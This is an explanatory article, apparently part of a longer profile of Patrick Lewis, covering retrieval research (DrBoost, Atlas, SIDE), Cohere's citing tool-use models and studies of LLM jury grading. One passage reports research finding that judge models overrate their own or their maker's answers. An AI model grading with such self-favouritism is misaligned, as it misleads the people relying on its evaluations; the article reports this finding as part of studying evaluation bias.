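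*Boosted Dense Retriever* (Lewis, Oğuz and colleagues, 2021) sought to reduce the space that dense retrieval needs. Lewis was the first of six authors, who included Yih, Petroni and Riedel, and a footnote credits some of the six equally. DPR's vectors for Wikipedia, each 768 numbers long, took up about 65 gigabytes. DrBoost trains several small retrievers in turn, each on the mistakes of those before it, and joins their short vectors into one of 160 or 192 numbers. On Natural Questions, the answer was in its top 20 passages 81.3% of the time, compared with 82.7% for the full-sized retriever. Further compression brought the index down to 0.84 gigabytes with little loss of accuracy. However, DrBoost did worse than an ordinary retriever of the same size on all four tests from unfamiliar subject areas.

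### Retrieval in a larger model

By 2022 the largest language models could learn a new task from a few examples. In *Atlas*, Izacard, Lewis and colleagues (2022) asked whether a model needs to store a huge number of facts in its weights to do this. Lewis and Izacard were joint first authors of the paper, which had ten authors in total.

Atlas combines a dense retriever with T5 and reads 20 passages the way FiD does. Before Atlas learns any particular task, both parts train together on text from Wikipedia and the web, using retrieved passages to fill in short stretches of hidden text.

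The retriever learns from how much each passage helps. If q is the text with gaps, a is the missing text and d_k is one of the retrieved passages, the target weight for that passage is:

p_k = p(a | d_k, q) / Σ_i p(a | d_i, q)

Training moves the retriever's own weights for the passages towards these targets. In the earlier two-passage example, the answer had a probability of 0.09 with passage 1 and 0.18 with passage 2, so the targets would be one third and two thirds, regardless of which passage the retriever had given more weight.

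In trials with a 3-billion-weight version, most of the benefit came from the language model learning to use retrieved passages. With 64 training examples from Natural Questions, T5 without retrieval scored 6.5%. Adding retrieval only when training on those examples brought it to 9.0%. Training the language model with retrieved passages beforehand raised the score to 39.9%, and training the retriever at that earlier stage too raised it to 45.0%. With 1,024 examples, the retriever's early training gave no extra benefit.

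The full-sized Atlas, with 11 billion weights, scored 42.4% on Natural Questions with 64 examples. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, scored 39.6%, and Chinchilla, with 70 billion, scored 35.5%. The comparison was not quite equal, since Atlas adjusted its weights using the examples while the other models only received them in the prompt.

Atlas did less well on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. With five examples per subject, it scored 47.9%, compared with 43.9% for GPT-3 and 67.5% for Chinchilla. Retrieval made up for Atlas's smaller size much better on factual questions than on exams.

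People can read the text that Atlas searches, so Izacard and colleagues could also check it for leaked exam questions. They estimated that 2.8% of the MMLU questions were in their web text. Removing suspect passages lowered one score only from 56.4% to 55.8%. They pointed out that this check is much harder for a model without retrieval, whose training text may be far larger.

They also repeated the RAG paper's experiment of swapping the index, using facts that changed between 2017 and 2020, such as which club a footballer plays for. Atlas, trained on the 2017 answers, got 57.7% of them right with a 2017 copy of Wikipedia. With a 2020 copy and no retraining, it got 53.1% of the 2020 answers right. T5 alone got 12.1% of the 2017 answers and 2.9% of the 2020 answers right.

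### Checking Wikipedia's citations

Most of these systems treated Wikipedia as accurate. In *Improving Wikipedia Verifiability with AI*, Petroni, Broscheit and colleagues (2022) checked Wikipedia's own sources. Their system, SIDE, looks for citations that do not support the sentence they follow and suggests better ones. Lewis was fourth of 13 authors, who also included Piktus, Izacard and Riedel. Meta presented SIDE as a way for human editors to find the most doubtful citations quickly.

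SIDE uses a sentence and its surrounding text to search 134 million web pages by keyword and dense retrieval. A second model then scores how well each page, including the one already cited, supports the sentence. If a new page gets the highest score, SIDE proposes it. The scoring model learned from millions of existing citations, on the assumption that they are usually better than the other pages the search finds. It had no examples of bad citations, yet with a strict threshold, about 90% of the citations it flagged were ones that editors had marked as failing, though it caught only 15% of the failing citations in the test.

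For the main human evaluation, the team chose 2,016 sentences for which SIDE ranked a new source above the existing one. Five crowd workers compared the two sources for each sentence without knowing which was which. For the 10% of citations that SIDE rated worst, the workers preferred its suggestion 70% of the time. But they often disagreed with one another, with agreement of 0.2 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also missed evidence, partly because they saw only one passage from each source. When the team rechecked 136 Wikipedia citations in which the workers had found no support, about 30% fully supported the sentence.

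In a smaller test, 43 Wikipedia users gave 106 judgements on doubtful citations and could read the full sources. They chose SIDE's source in 26% of cases and the existing one in 16%. SIDE's suggestions therefore won over 60% more preferences, as the paper states, but in most cases the users did not choose them. The result supports using SIDE to direct editors' attention more than letting it replace citations by itself. SIDE also assumes that the Wikipedia sentence is true, so it could find a source for a mistake.

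Those figures are from the 2022 preprint. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in October 2023, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Wikipedia at 24*. By then Petroni was at Samaya AI, a London company, as Scientific American reported, and Lewis was at Cohere.

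## What has he done at Cohere since 2022?

Cohere is a Canadian company that sells to governments and businesses. Its products cover each stage of a RAG system: Embed turns text into vectors, Rerank reorders search results, and Command writes the answers. On 16 September 2026, Cohere announced an agreement to combine with Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, in a reported $20 billion deal (Deutscher, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*). The merged company would have more than 1,000 employees and headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, but regulators still had to approve the deal.

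Lewis joined Cohere in 2022, according to TIME. The show notes for Machine Learning Street Talk's *#100 Dr. PATRICK LEWIS (co:here)* introduce him as a research scientist based in London, and Weaviate Podcast used the same title in November 2023. Merritt's NVIDIA article from that month describes him as leading a RAG team. By September 2024 he was director of machine learning. Cohere's author list for a model it released in 2025 includes him, but public sources from 2025 and 2026 don't appear to give a newer title or report that he has left. In August 2025 Cohere also recruited Joelle Pineau, who had headed AI research at Meta, his former employer, as chief AI officer, according to Hemmadi (2025), *Cohere lands ex-Meta AI star Joelle Pineau*.

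### Models that search and cite

TIME credits Lewis with extending RAG at Cohere by creating systems that cite their external sources, which makes their answers easier to check. The models Cohere sells for this purpose are Command R and the larger Command R+, both from 2024, and Command A, which has 111 billion weights. Cohere's technical report *Command A* (2025) includes Lewis in an alphabetical list of well over a hundred people, but the list doesn't show which parts he worked on.

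The 2020 RAG model searched once per input and did not mark which passage a statement came from. In Command A, search is one kind of tool use. The developer gives the model a description of each available tool, such as a search engine, a calculator or a company database. The model writes out a plan, then either calls a tool or gives its final answer. When it calls a tool, the surrounding software pauses the model, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's text, and the cycle starts again. Cohere adapted this loop from a published method called ReAct.

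Suppose someone asks such a model who supervised the doctorate of the RAG paper's first author. It might proceed like this:

1. The model plans to find the author's name first, and searches for the paper. Passage A is the list of authors, which starts with Patrick Lewis.
2. It searches for Lewis's doctorate. Passage B is a podcast biography according to which he divided his time between FAIR and UCL, "working with Sebastian Riedel and Pontus Stenetorp". Passage C is about Mike Lewis, who has a doctorate from Edinburgh.
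3. It answers that Riedel and Stenetorp supervised Patrick Lewis, and cites passage A for the authorship and passage B for the supervisors.

A single search on the original question could easily miss passage B, which does not mention the RAG paper. The model can write the second query only after reading the result of the first.

Command A learned this behaviour from examples that each contained a request, a set of tools, a written plan, the tool calls with their outputs, and a response that cited the outputs. Trained annotators wrote some of the examples, and several people reviewed each one. Cohere generated others by machine and used language models to check their quality. It then trained the model further on pairs of responses, in which a majority vote of at least three annotators had decided the better one. Cohere also trained separate expert versions of the model for six specialities,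 including RAG, code and mathematics, and then merged their weights.

Across ten datasets of conversations about documents, Command A averaged 72.9, ahead of GPT-4o at 66.6 and DeepSeek V3 at 40.3. On the other four RAG tests, it tied with GPT-4o on two, narrowly won one and lost one. Longer tasks were harder. On Taubench, a simulation of customer support in which the model has to look up and change records, it completed 60.0% of the retail tasks on one attempt, but the chance of completing the same task four times in a row was only 40.4%. GPT-4o's figures were similar, at 60.6% and 37.7%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones are much more capable.

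Searching in several steps can also leak information. The Weaviate notes give an example from ConcurrentQA, a project on questions that draw on both private and public text. An employee asks who the father of "our new CEO" is. The system finds the CEO's name in internal documents, then has to send it to a public search engine, and the search may reveal an unannounced appointment.

### A jury in place of one judge

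Answers in full sentences are harder to grade than the short ones in Lewis's earlier tests. The usual automatic method checked whether the response contained the reference answer's exact words. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, found that this method unfairly penalised Cohere's models because they tended to write dates in the British or Canadian style. Lewis was the last of the paper's nine authors, who were all at Cohere and included Aleksandra Piktus.

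The common alternative in 2024 was to have GPT-4 grade every answer. That was expensive, and earlier research had shown that models recognise and favour their own writing. Verga and colleagues proposed an LLM jury of three smaller models from different companies: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Each juror grades alone. On factual questions it votes "correct" or "incorrect", and the majority decides. On open-ended chatbot requests it gives a score from 1 to 5, and the jury takes the average because three jurors often won't have a majority for any one score.

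To check the grades, Cohere's own annotators looked at anonymised answers and judged whether each contained the reference answer. The team then measured how well each judge agreed with them, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

p_o is the share of answers on which the two agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 90% and would agree on 70% by chance, kappa is 0.2 / 0.3, or about 0.67.

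| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | 0.651 | 0.827 | 0.662 |
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| Jury of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The jury clearly beat GPT-4 but was hardly better than its own best member. It led the best single model by 0.014 on Natural Questions and 0.004 on TriviaQA, while Haiku alone did slightly better than the jury on HotpotQA. The best single model changed from one dataset to another, so using a jury protects against picking the wrong judge.

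GPT-4's poor performance on Natural Questions was also partly due to its instructions. Verga and colleagues suspected that it was using its own knowledge when it only needed to compare an answer with a reference. When they told it not to "overthink", its kappa rose from 0.627 to 0.725, about level with GPT-3.5. The same instruction made GPT-3.5 perform much worse.

The team also found evidence of favouritism. On Bamboogle, a set of questions that need several searches, each model that was both judge and contestant overrated its own answers more than any other judge overrated them. On a set of difficult chatbot requests, GPT-4 ranked another version of GPT-4 second, whereas human voters had put it fourth. The jury's ranking of models correlated more closely with the human ranking (0.917) than GPT-4's did (0.817).

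At the time, the jury cost $1.25 per million tokens read and $4.25 per million written. GPT-4 Turbo cost seven to eight times as much, at $10 and $30. The paper covers only three types of task and essentially one set of jurors, and it leaves open how to choose them.

Cohere later used the method to produce the Command A scores on RAG tests given above. If it used the same three judge models as in 2024, one of them was also made by Cohere.

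### Do the jurors make separate mistakes?

Majority voting corrects errors only when the jurors err on different answers. If three jurors are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If they always err together, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single juror.

Four studies from 2026 put real juries much nearer the second case. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli then measured how strongly the models' errors were correlated and converted the result into a number of independent votes:

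n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ)

With k = 9 judges and an average correlation φ of 0.391, this gives 2.18. All nine judges were wrong together on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if they were independent. The panel scored 72.0%, about the same as its best member's 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member scored 6.5 and 2.5 points higher than the panel.

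Other studies tested different panels of judges. Li, Yu and Li's *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found that 32 judges were still worth only about two votes on the same kind of task. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a somewhat better figure of 3.51 for ten judges, and concludes that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that juries made of copies of one model barely improved as they grew. One small model went from 46.3% correct alone to 48.2% with five copies. Mixed juries also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent.

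These results undercut the assumption that models from different companies make different mistakes, so a unanimous jury is weaker evidence than it looks. Unanimous panels in Kohli's test were right 90.9% of the time, but they would have been right almost always if their votes had been independent. The results matter less for the 2024 paper's practical advice. Its jury had three members, who at Kohli's average correlation are worth about 1.7 independent votes, so a small jury wastes less than a large one. Kohli's task also differs considerably from comparing an answer with a reference, and it used items on which people often disagree.

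The jury paper reports every judge separately, although Kohli writes that it compared the panel with the average single judge. The panel beat the best of them in two of the three question-answering comparisons above. More importantly, correlated errors do not remove the protection against favouritism, because if one juror favours its own company's model, the other two can still outvote it, provided they don't share its preference.

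Li and colleagues also studied the question that Verga's team had left open. They started with the five or seven most accurate judges and let a search program replace up to two of them. The best swaps removed judges ranked between first and sixth and added judges ranked between fifteenth and thirty-second. These swaps raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points and a measure of how varied the errors were by 25% to 56%. The strongest judges had been making many of the same errors, so a weaker judge that made different ones added more to the panel.

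### Toxicity, memory and reasoning

*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, which the CSAuthors bibliography dates to 2023, is also about evaluation. It is one of three papers on toxic language that Lewis co-wrote with members of Cohere's research lab. Researchers often measured toxicity by sending text to an outside scoring service whose owner updates it without keeping old versions available. When the team rescored earlier models' output with the updated service, the models' ranking changed. A newer model could therefore look safer than an older one simply because its developers had tested it later.

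*Goodtriever*, from the same year, used retrieval to make a model's writing less toxic. It keeps one store of toxic text and one of harmless text, and uses the closest matches in each to shift the probability of the next word. As with the Wikipedia index in the RAG paper, people can update the stores without retraining the model. A 2024 follow-up, *From One to Many*, extended the work to languages other than English.

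*SnapKV* (2024) reduces the memory a model needs for long inputs. As a model reads, it saves intermediate results for every token so that it doesn't have to recompute them. SnapKV uses the last part of the prompt to predict which of these results the model will need for its answer, and discards most of the rest. This makes long inputs more practical, which slightly weakens one of the usual arguments for retrieval.

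Lewis was third of five authors on *FLARE*, which appeared at the EMNLP conference in 2025, according to dblp. Erik Arakelyan was first author, and Pat Verga was another co-author. In FLARE, a language model turns a question into facts and rules written as code, then works through the code step by step without running it in outside software. Researchers can compare the model's reasoning with the code, for instance by counting how many of the relations it defined never appear in its later steps. The ACL Anthology's abstract reports that more faithful reasoning correlated with better performance. Successful attempts had 8.6% more overlap between the relations in the code and those in the reasoning, and 3.6% fewer unused relations. These correlations don't show that making a model more faithful would make it more accurate.

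### What he has said about sources and evaluation

Lewis told TIME he hopes the whole world could one day come "with footnotes that you can investigate if you want".

It also depends on the footnotes being right, and the model writes those as well as the answer. In the example of the doctorate, the model could have cited passage C, which is about the wrong Lewis. Even the answer given there goes slightly beyond its source. In passage B, Lewis is "working with" Riedel and Stenetorp, but the model wrote that they supervised him. They did, but a reader who checked the footnote would not find that there. The Command A scores would not reveal the problem, because the jury compared the answer with a reference answer and not with the passages it cited. Lewis had worked on a Wikipedia citation checker at Meta, and he knew from it that footnotes written by people fail in the same way.

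Retrieval has a similar limit as a remedy for hallucination. The Command A report describes outside sources as reducing hallucinations and ensuring accurate information about events after training. The claim about hallucinations fits the RAG paper's results, but "ensuring" is too strong, because a source can be wrong or out of date and a model can misread a good one. MLST's notes for a second interview, filmed in Seattle in June 2024, list the balance between faithfulness and fluency as a topic. A model that combines several passages into one readable paragraph has more chances to change their meaning than a model that quotes them.

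That interview also covered the difficulty of evaluation, which the jury paper explains most fully. Good test questions are hard to find. Multiple-choice tests avoid grading free text, but they often measure a different skill from the one people want to use. Word matching rejects correct answers in an unexpected form, and model judges have their own biases. Lewis had earlier found that test questions had leaked into training data, which is another reason evaluation is difficult.

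The 2024 interview was the sixth video in a partnership between the podcast and Cohere. The hosts said that nobody had told them what to say, but the notes also call Cohere's models "amazing for RAG". TIME disclosed a looser connection to Cohere through Salesforce, which has invested in the company and whose chief executive, Marc Benioff, owns the magazine.

Lewis seems to have said little in public about regulation or the wider risks of AI. Neither subject comes up in the TIME profile or in the topic lists for his three podcast interviews, which cover only retrieval, evaluation and how people might work with these systems.
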